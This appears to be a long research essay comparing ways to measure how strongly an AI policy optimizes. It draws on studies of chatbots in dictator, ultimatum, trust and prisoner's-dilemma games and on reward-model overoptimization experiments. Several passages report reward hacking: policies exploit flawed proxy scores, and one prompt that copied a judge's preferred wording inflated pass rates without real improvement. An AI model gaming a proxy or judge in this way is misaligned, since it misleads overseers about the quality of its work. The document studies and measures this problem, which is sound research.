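In the trust game, too, the choice that theory predicts is not the most profitable one. A selfish banker returns nothing, so an investor who expects selfish bankers sends nothing. But Affonso reports that human bankers return about 37 per cent of the tripled amount on average. Each dollar sent therefore brings back $1.11 on average, so an investor who wants to make money should send some. In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder in theory accepts any positive offer, so a selfish proposer offers almost nothing. But people reject low offers, and a proposer who ignores this earns less.

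### ChatGPT in 2023

*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) compared two versions of ChatGPT with 88,595 people who had played economic games on MobLab between 2015 and 2023. The players came from 59 countries and were mostly college and high school students. The chatbots were March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the study calls ChatGPT-3, and GPT-4. Each chatbot played every role in 30 separate sessions, for imaginary money.

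The study's main test measured how closely a chatbot's choices resembled people's. The researchers drew one choice at random from the chatbot's sessions and one from the human players, then checked which was more common among people. GPT-4's choice was more common in 45 per cent of draws and less common in 31 per cent, with ties in the rest. GPT-3.5 did worse than a random person, with its choice more common in 30 per cent of draws and less common in 45 per cent.

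This test rewards typical choices. As Mei and colleagues point out, a chatbot that always made the most common human choice would never lose, even though no real population behaves that way. The test is therefore a poor guide to optimization. A payoff maximizer would pass it wherever selfishness is common and fail it elsewhere.

The payoffs are more informative. The table gives the average earnings of each player and their partner when the partner's choices came from the human data. The banker's figures assume that the investor has sent $50.

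| Role | People's own payoff | GPT-4's own payoff | Partner's payoff with people | Partner's payoff with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | $74 | $50 | $26 | $50 |
| Ultimatum, proposer | $34 | $46 | $35 | $46 |
| Ultimatum, responder | $35 | $38 | $34 | $40 |
| Trust, investor | $111 | $108 | $76 | $84 |
| Trust, banker | $91 | $61 | $109 | $139 |
| Public goods | $9.0 | $8.4 | $9.0 | $9.7 |

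GPT-4 gave exactly half, or $50, in every dictator session. Human players gave $26 on average, so no more than about half of them can have given over $50. The even split therefore shows at most about 1 bit of optimization for the player's own payoff. The true figure is probably much lower. It would be 0.15 bits if one player in ten gave more than half.

In the ultimatum game, the same even split earned the proposer $12 more than people's own offers did, because responders rarely rejected it. When GPT-4 was the responder, its most common answer was to accept as little as $1, which maximizes the responder's payoff whatever the proposer offers. Fewer than a fifth of people would accept so little, so this answer scores at least 2.3 bits. A researcher who tested GPT-4 only as a responder might have called it a fairly strong payoff maximizer, but its choices as a dictator rule that out.

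Mei and colleagues then looked for the goal that best fit the chatbots' choices, among goals of the form *b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff, where *b* = 1 is pure selfishness and *b* = 0 is pure generosity. For each *b*, they calculated how far the actual choices fell short of the best result a player could get against the human data. For both chatbots, the shortfall was smallest at *b* = 0.5, as if they gave their own and their partner's payoffs equal weight. For people, it was smallest at 0.6.

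This formula can't explain the even split, since at *b* = 0.5 every division of $100 has the same value. The study therefore also includes a version that takes the square root of each payoff before weighting it, which favours equal outcomes. In that version, keeping $50 is best at *b* = 0.5, and keeping $74, the average amount people kept, is best at about *b* = 0.63.

GPT-4's low payoff reading when it played dictator therefore shows only that it wasn't pursuing money for itself. The evidence that it pursued a shared payoff is also limited, because the best-fitting *b* was 1 in the ultimatum game and around 0.5 in the others.

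One game in the study, the bomb risk game, has no partner. A player opens some of 100 boxes and earns money for each, but loses everything if one of the opened boxes holds a bomb. Opening 50 boxes gives the highest average payoff, and both chatbots mostly opened 50. They could evidently find the most profitable choice when nobody else's money was involved, so it is less likely that GPT-4 gave half in the dictator game because it was confused. Their percentile among human players would not have shown this ability, because 50 was also the most common choice among people.

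### Newer models and reasoning models

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, repeated the comparison with five families of chatbots and 50 answers per game. Most flagship models again split the money evenly. All five were further than people from maximizing their own payoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually split the money evenly in the dictator game but often offered its partner $90 or more as the proposer in the ultimatum game.

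Affonso's April 2026 study covers 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. The models played alike in games of competition and coordination but very differently in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

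These studies report cooperation rates, which are easy to convert to payoff percentiles. In the first round, 55 per cent of MobLab players defected, so defecting scores 0.87 bits and cooperating scores zero.

| Player | Defects in first round | Average tail bits |
|---|---|---|
| People on MobLab | 55% | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 23% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8% | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 0.05 |
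| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40% | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | at least 81% | at least 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13% | 0.11 |
| GPT-5 Nano | over 97% | over 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0–1% | 0.01 or less |

The last four rows come from Affonso's games, which lasted ten rounds instead of five and had different payoffs, so the comparison with MobLab players is rough. Only GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash defect more than people do, and neither can exceed 0.87 bits.

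Scoring each move separately is also misleading when the game has several rounds. Affonso's version gave 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 5 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator. Some opponents played tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects scores 14 points, one who always cooperates scores 30, and one who cooperates until the last round and then defects scores 32, the maximum.

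GPT-5 Nano looks most like a payoff maximizer in the first round, but its constant defection earns less than half the maximum against tit-for-tat. Against a partner who always cooperates, it would earn 50, the highest possible score. Gemini 3 Pro came closer to the profitable pattern against tit-for-tat, usually cooperating in the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, when the other player could no longer respond. Defecting in the last round is the clearest profitable move in the game, but it scores at most 0.3 bits because people cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time by then.

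Affonso also found that the models' behaviour changed between versions. Cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. Measuring one version's behaviour is therefore a poor way to predict the next version's.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared ordinary language models with models that reason at length before answering. They played public-goods games in which players could join a group that punished free-riders, players who share in the pot without contributing to it. The ordinary models almost never free-rode, while the reasoning models did so much more often and ended up with lower payoffs. The reasoning models would therefore rank as stronger payoff maximizers if judged by each contribution, but as weaker ones if judged by final earnings.

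A player's best choice also depends on what it expects the other players to do. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimated how much money models expect the banker to return in the trust game, and found that these expectations predicted the models' decisions. An investor that sends nothing may be greedy and pessimistic, or generous and very pessimistic. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by telling the model what earlier bankers returned and checking whether it sends more when sending is more profitable.

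### Games the models have read about

Language models' training data includes descriptions of these games, so their choices may repeat published results. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) used the less famous 11–20 game because the models they tested could recite the instructions of classic games almost perfectly. Each player asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount, plus 20 more if the request is exactly one less than the other player's.

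The most common request among 108 people was 17. Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with each of eight models, and the most advanced models mostly asked for 20 or 19. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels, but asking for 16 earns more on average if over a fifth of opponents ask for 17. The models had matched or exceeded human reasoning in the famous guessing game, so some of that success may have come from memory.

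Changing the payoffs of a familiar game is a stronger test, because the remembered answer is no longer correct. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) changed the ultimatum game so that a responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer. The best policy is to reject any offer below 40. Twelve open models each responded to a fixed series of offers between 10 and 50 points.

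A small version of DeepSeek's R1, the only one of the twelve models trained to reason, was also the only one to set the right threshold. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95 per cent of cases and accepted those of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which puts its threshold close to people's in the ordinary game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40.

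The experimenter can score choices in the changed game without a human reference by counting the points each choice gives up. A percentile would require new human data, because the people in the original experiments never faced these payoffs. Bin Tareaf tested only models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models may adapt better.

### Wording, roles and imaginary money

Small changes to the instructions can greatly change a model's choices. When Mei and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer as a mathematician, it accepted $1 in most ultimatum games, but when they told it to answer as a legislator, it usually demanded $50. The model's measured optimization therefore ranges from above 2 bits to near zero, depending on its assigned job.

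Changing a prompt can change a model's choices even when the change adds no information. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, listing the two options in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Across all the games where he could run the statistical test, changes to the model's instructions, such as this one, shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons, while changes that only presented the same information differently shifted it in 8 of 71.

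The description of the other player also affects how models choose. *Social Priors* (2026) compared prosocial and antisocial versions of a model in the trust game. After the other player had reciprocated in ten exchanges, the antisocial version sent $7.30 to a person with no further description but $3.70 to someone described as a user of an AI assistant. The prosocial version sent about $8.60 to both.

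People also respond to wording, so a model's sensitivity to it doesn't by itself make the comparison invalid. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used several wordings of the dictator game, with pots of $5 to $15, and found that models that reason before answering gave more when the researchers induced sadness, a shift in the same direction as in people. But an experimenter who uses one wording can't tell a stable tendency from an accident of phrasing. It is easy to shuffle the order of the options, reword the rules several ways, and report the range of readings. If the range covers most of the distance from zero to the ceiling, the model has no stable reading.

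Another objection is that the model has nothing to gain. Mei and colleagues couldn't pay the chatbots, so they asked them how they would behave. A model that gives away imaginary dollars might act differently with a real budget, and one that keeps them may be following the convention that players try to win.

The reading describes behaviour under the game's stated payoffs, but it can't show that the model wants money. One remedy is to run each game twice, once with neutral instructions and once with an instruction to earn as much as possible. If a model ranks high when told to maximize and splits evenly otherwise, its even split reflects its default behaviour and not a lack of skill. A better remedy would be to give an AI agent a real budget for a real task and record whether it takes more than its share. People would have to do the same task to supply the reference distribution.

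### One model and a crowd of people

Language models' choices vary much less than those of human populations. Xie and colleagues found this for all five flagship models, and noted that a newer version of GPT-4 varied less than older ones in every game but one.

Mei and colleagues caution against reading too much into the chatbot's consistency. Each person in their data played once, so the human distribution shows differences between people, while the chatbot's shows how much one player varies over 30 sessions. A single person asked 30 times might be just as consistent. This mismatch matters most for KL divergence. If 30 per cent of people give exactly half, a model that always gives half has a KL divergence of 1.2 nats from the human distribution, though it earns less than most people. Tail bits are less affected because they rank each choice separately. But 30 identical answers to one question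 are closer to one observation than to 30, so a small standard error on the average tail bits can be misleading.

The narrow range of a model's choices matters once many people use the same model. In a population where a third of dictators keep everything, other players are more generous, so a negotiator who meets a selfish player can hope for a better one next time. There is no such variation when the same model behaves the same way in a million negotiations.

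The human samples are also a problem. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their players were students and that the reference population should be broader. Experimental conditions matter at least as much. People give about half as much when nobody, including the experimenter, can tell who gave what. In one experiment where dictators could identify the recipient, they gave 52 per cent on average, and about 40 per cent of them gave more than half.

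These differences change the highest score a policy can get. The same payoff-maximizing policy would score only 0.7 bits if 60 per cent of people kept everything under full anonymity, but 3.3 bits if 10 per cent did so when they could see the recipient. The reference should therefore consist of people who had as much information about the other player, and as much privacy, as the model was told it had.

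The human reference group should also match the kind of opponent. In the three-player guessing game, 15.3 per cent of people chose zero when they played against language models, compared with 4.2 per cent against other people. A model that chose zero would score 2.7 bits relative to the first group and 4.6 relative to the second. Neither group is an exact match when two AI agents negotiate.

### Models trained on human choices

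Collecting new human data for every game and wording is slow, so an experimenter could instead use a model that predicts human choices as the reference, even for a game that nobody has played. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built the best-known example, *Centaur*, by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on Psych-101, a large collection of human decisions in psychology experiments. Such a model gives a probability for every choice, so in a game with few options the experimenter can compute tail bits and KL directly, without sampling.

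The predictions must give the right share of people making each choice, including rare choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur predicts decisions well on tests drawn from the kind of data it was trained on, but objects on theoretical grounds to treating it as a model of human thought. When Gao and colleagues gave Centaur the 11–20 game, its choices did not match the human distribution. Only a version of GPT-4o trained on the game's published results matched it, and Gao and colleagues think that model was copying those results.

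An error in a predicted share directly changes the measurement. If a simulated population kept everything in the dictator game 10 per cent of the time, when the correct figure was 36 per cent, a payoff maximizer would score 3.3 bits instead of 1.5 and look much more unusual than it is. Before relying on a simulated population, an experimenter should check its predictions against recorded human choices in several similar games that weren't in its training data.

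## Tests on policies whose optimization strength is known

An experimenter can check a measure of optimization on policies whose strength is already known, because the experimenter set it. The setting may be *n* in best-of-*n* sampling, the number of training steps, or the size of a KL penalty or budget. A good measure should meet three requirements:

- Its reading rises when the experimenter raises the strength.
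- Policies that optimize equally hard by different methods get about the same reading.
- A change in skill or style alone doesn't affect the reading.

Comparing methods requires an outside standard for when two policies optimize equally hard. Researchers usually match policies on their gain in the proxy score. This favours tail bits and equivalent *n*, which are computed from a score, over KL divergence, which isn't.

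### Reinforcement learning against best-of-*n*

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied overoptimization, which people had often noticed but rarely measured because human ratings are expensive. They replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers for the proxy score, using reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling.

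With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

gold score with best-of-*n* = *d*(α − β*d*)

gold score with reinforcement learning = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger β makes the gold score fall sooner, and β shrank as the proxy model grew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails at very small KL, because its slope there is infinite.

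The curves are averages over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34, while the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

Within a single method, KL worked well as a measure of strength. It rose steadily during reinforcement learning, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. But reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-*n* to improve the gold score and to pass its peak. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms optimize. They noted that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a tiny but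 well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

Splitting KL by score explains much of the difference between best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning, because best-of-*n* has no style part when the proxy is the score: it doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs with the same score. If a reinforcement learning policy has the same distribution of proxy scores as best-of-9 but a KL of 10 nats instead of 1.3, the extra 8.7 nats come from changes that the proxy didn't reward.

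In a 2024 experiment on small transformer networks, measured optimization mostly tracked reward, but the trained policies typically changed the world more than they needed to for the reward they earned. The metric depends only on outcomes, so it may not match whatever goal the network represents internally.

When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to reach the same gold score, but it peaked at a higher gold score. The similarity supports tail bits, which rank outputs by such a score, but only indirectly, because the comparison used average scores, and two policies with the same average can place their outputs differently in the reference's ranking.

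KL and proxy score gave different estimates of optimization strength when runs had a KL penalty. At the same KL, penalized runs reached higher proxy scores than unpenalized ones but no higher gold scores, so the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also varied the policy's skill by comparing models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. KL therefore did not reflect this difference in skill, but only because each model was compared with its own starting point. The experiment covered just two sizes.

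If the smaller model had been the reference for both models, the larger one would have looked optimized before any reward training. For example, suppose a more capable model has not been trained on the score, and its scores have the same bell-shaped spread as the reference's but average one standard deviation higher. It would win 76 per cent of comparisons with the reference, which gives an equivalent *n* of about 3, and would average 3.2 tail bits, compared with the reference's 1.44.

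### What later work confirmed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline in win rate, and may have made it worse. The same curve shape therefore appears in another family of methods. Since α and β are fitted, the shared shape doesn't show that one nat represents the same amount of optimization in both families.

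*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to compare best-of-*n* with an approximation of the ideal KL-penalized policy. The approximation re-weighted the sampled answers to each prompt according to their proxy scores. With either method, the highest gold score reached grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy.

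The paper also proves that if gold scores follow a bell curve under the reference, a policy's average gain in gold score can't exceed √(2 × KL) standard deviations. Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats, so its gain can't exceed 1.92, and it gains 1.77 if it selects by the gold score itself. A policy whose KL comes from changes unrelated to the gold score may gain almost nothing. KL therefore gives only an upper limit on the gain, and experimenters have to calculate the actual gain from the scores.

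The two methods in this paper give results that agree, but this doesn't settle the doubt about comparing algorithms. Both methods re-weight reference answers by score, so neither makes the unrewarded changes that reinforcement learning makes. The paper leaves tests on trained policies to future work.

### Selection methods, where exact answers exist

For methods that choose among samples, we can calculate all three readings exactly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* replaces each proxy score with its percentile among reference answers, so each method becomes a distribution over percentiles. The paper introduces best-of-Poisson sampling, which draws a random number of answers (one plus a Poisson-distributed count) and keeps the best. At the same average percentile, this method's KL is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum, which the ideal KL-penalized policy achieves.

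In the table, every policy beats a random reference answer 90 per cent of the time, so each has an equivalent *n* of 9 by win rate. The ideal KL-penalized policy uses the percentile as its reward. The last policy also begins every answer with a phrase that is unrelated to the score and appears in 1 in 100 reference answers.

| Policy | Average tail bits | KL from the reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|
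| Best-of-9 | 4.08 | 1.31 |
| Best-of-Poisson, 9.9 draws on average | 4.14 | 1.30 |
| Ideal KL-penalized policy | 4.15 | 1.30 |
| 0.2-quantilizer | 3.76 | 1.61 |
| Best-of-9 with a fixed opening phrase | 4.08 | 5.91 |

The first three policies score nearly the same on both measures. Of the four policies that only select, the quantilizer has the highest KL but the fewest tail bits, because it treats everything above its cut-off alike. Adding the opening phrase leaves the tail bits unchanged and raises the KL to that of best-of-1,000.

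The number of samples drawn can also be a poor guide to strength. In soft best-of-*n*, the experimenter draws *n* answers and picks one at random, favouring higher scores to a degree set by a parameter λ. At λ = 0, every answer is equally likely to be picked, so soft best-of-1,000 is the same as the reference. With λ = 10 applied to percentiles, the equivalent *n* of soft best-of-1,000 is about 9.

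None of these readings shows when stronger optimization starts to do harm. In one of the paper's experiments, a small model wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt, and the experimenters made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. With only the top 5 per cent reversed, a well-tuned soft best-of-*n* got about 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-*n* from *n* = 50 onwards. At *n* = 50, plain best-of-*n* chooses an answer from the reversed group 92 per cent of the time. Tail bits and KL both rise smoothly through the whole range.

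### The same strength aimed at different scores

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried to stop best-of-*n* from choosing answers that exploit the reward model. They trained a second network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. Their method, which they call caution, therefore subtracts a penalty from the answer's score.

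They drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open language model, and recorded whether the chosen answer was correct. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems, and BigBench-Hard is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Reward model, at its best *n* | Reward model, *n* = 512 | Caution alone, *n* = 512 | Both, *n* = 512 |
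|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The three ways of choosing at *n* = 512 have the same strength. If no scores tie and no answers repeat, each has a KL of 5.24 nats from the reference, because the KL of best-of-*n* doesn't depend on what the score rewards. Each also averages 9.8 tail bits when ranked by the score it used. Yet on BigBench-Hard, one is right 1.7 per cent of the time and another 22.1 per cent. A measurement of strength can't and shouldn't show this difference, which appears only when the experimenter ranks the chosen answers by correctness.

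Yu and colleagues give examples from GSM8K in which the two scores place the same answer near opposite ends of the ranking. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000, but with the penalty it fell to 996th. A short, correct answer to another problem rose from 976th to first with the penalty. Each answer therefore gets about 10 bits by one score and almost none by the other.

### Weights, selection and prompts

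Developers can also optimize a system by rewriting its prompt, and Wahi asks how to compare this with training the weights and selecting among samples. The budget is computing power for training, samples for selection, and permitted edits for prompts, and these don't convert into one another. A one-line instruction can change behaviour much more than a long addition. In one production system, an altered prompt that adopted an automatic judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate on one of the judge's criteria from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

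Wahi therefore measures all three by the KL divergence between the resulting outputs and the original ones. He illustrates this with an imaginary system that has five outputs, two of which are rare, poor and overrated by the proxy. He represents training by a flexible re-weighting of the outputs, and prompting by a more restricted one. We can use his numbers to compare the measures by setting each method to the same average proxy score, 0.79, up from 0.30 for the reference.

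| Method | KL, in nats | Average tail bits | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Training (flexible re-weighting) | 1.19 | 3.05 | 0.67 |
| Selection (best-of-9) | 1.21 | 2.99 | 0.68 |
| Prompting (restricted re-weighting) | 1.22 | 3.32 | 0.60 |

At this proxy score, the three KLs differ by less than 3 per cent. Tail bits are higher for prompting because it gives the top-ranked output a probability of 11 per cent, against 4 per cent for selection. That output is one of the overrated ones, so this extra probability also lowers prompting's true reward. By tail bits, prompting is about as strong as best-of-12, although its average proxy score matches best-of-9.

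The close agreement on KL isn't evidence about real systems. Wahi describes the re-weightings as stand-ins, not as models of how training or prompting works. Neither re-weighting can produce the unrewarded changes that increased the KL in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

KL limits how far the policy's average proxy error can be from the reference's. If the proxy's error on every output lies within a range of width *M*, the difference is at most *M* × √(KL / 2). For the prompting policy this limit is 0.78, and the actual difference is 0.20. A policy with a larger KL can still have a smaller error. Wahi gives an example with three outputs, only one of which the proxy overrates. A policy with a KL of 0.280 that moves probability away from the overrated output has a smaller error than one with a KL of only 0.013 that moves probability towards it.

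In a second version of the five-output example, the proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The prompting stand-in raises that output's probability from 50 to 92 per cent, and the true reward falls from 0.31 to 0.04. The KL is 0.44 nats and the average is 0.93 tail bits, just below the maximum of 1 for this output. Both measures correctly indicate weak optimization, and the true reward falls so far because the proxy is bad.

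### How each measure does

The table compares the measures against the requirements. "Experiment" marks measured results, and "argument" marks results that follow from a proof, a calculation or an invented example.

| Requirement | Tail bits | Equivalent *n* | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the strength set | Yes for best-of-*n* (argument). With reinforcement learning, average proxy scores rise (experiment), but no test has used ranks | Yes for best-of-*n*, by definition (argument). Untested for training steps | Yes for best-of-*n* (argument) and for training steps (experiment) |
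| Agrees across methods | Nearly, among selection methods (argument). Similar curves of gold against proxy score suggest it for reinforcement learning (experiment) | Nearly, among selection methods (argument). Its two definitions can disagree widely (argument) | Only among methods that re-weight by score (argument). Reinforcement learning uses far more than best-of-*n* (experiment) |
| Ignores style | Yes, if the score ignores it (argument) | Yes, if the score ignores it (argument) | No (experiment) |
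| Ignores skill | No, if the reference is a weaker model (argument) | No, if the reference is a weaker model (argument) | Yes in one test of two model sizes, each measured from its own start (experiment). No, if the reference is a weaker model (argument) |

Tail bits have the best record on paper and the thinnest experimental support. They also stop rising once a coarse score reaches its ceiling.

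Equivalent *n* is the easiest measure to interpret because the experimenter sets *n* directly. A reward-trained policy has no such setting, and experiments in which base models catch up after many samples give only an upper bound on its equivalent *n*.

Of the three measures, only KL has direct experimental evidence that it follows the strength of reward training. It also follows a fixed budget, since agents that Cohen and colleagues limited to 20 nats changed their behaviour more than those limited to 10. But 10 nats from reinforcement learning and 10 nats from best-of-*n* correspond to very different amounts of selection, so KL is safe only for comparing runs of the same method.

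One experiment could fill most of the untested cells. Several groups have already trained models to imitate best-of-*n* sampling, and an experimenter could train such imitators from one base model for *n* = 4, 16 and 64. If the imitation works, they should average 3.0, 4.9 and 6.8 tail bits on the score used for selection. Their KLs from the base model should be at least 0.64, 1.84 and 3.17 nats, and any excess would show how much training moves a model without improving its score. The controls would be a model tuned only to change its style and a larger model with no reward training. Reinforcement learning runs matched to the imitators on average proxy score would then show whether tail bits agree across methods when the policy is a trained network.
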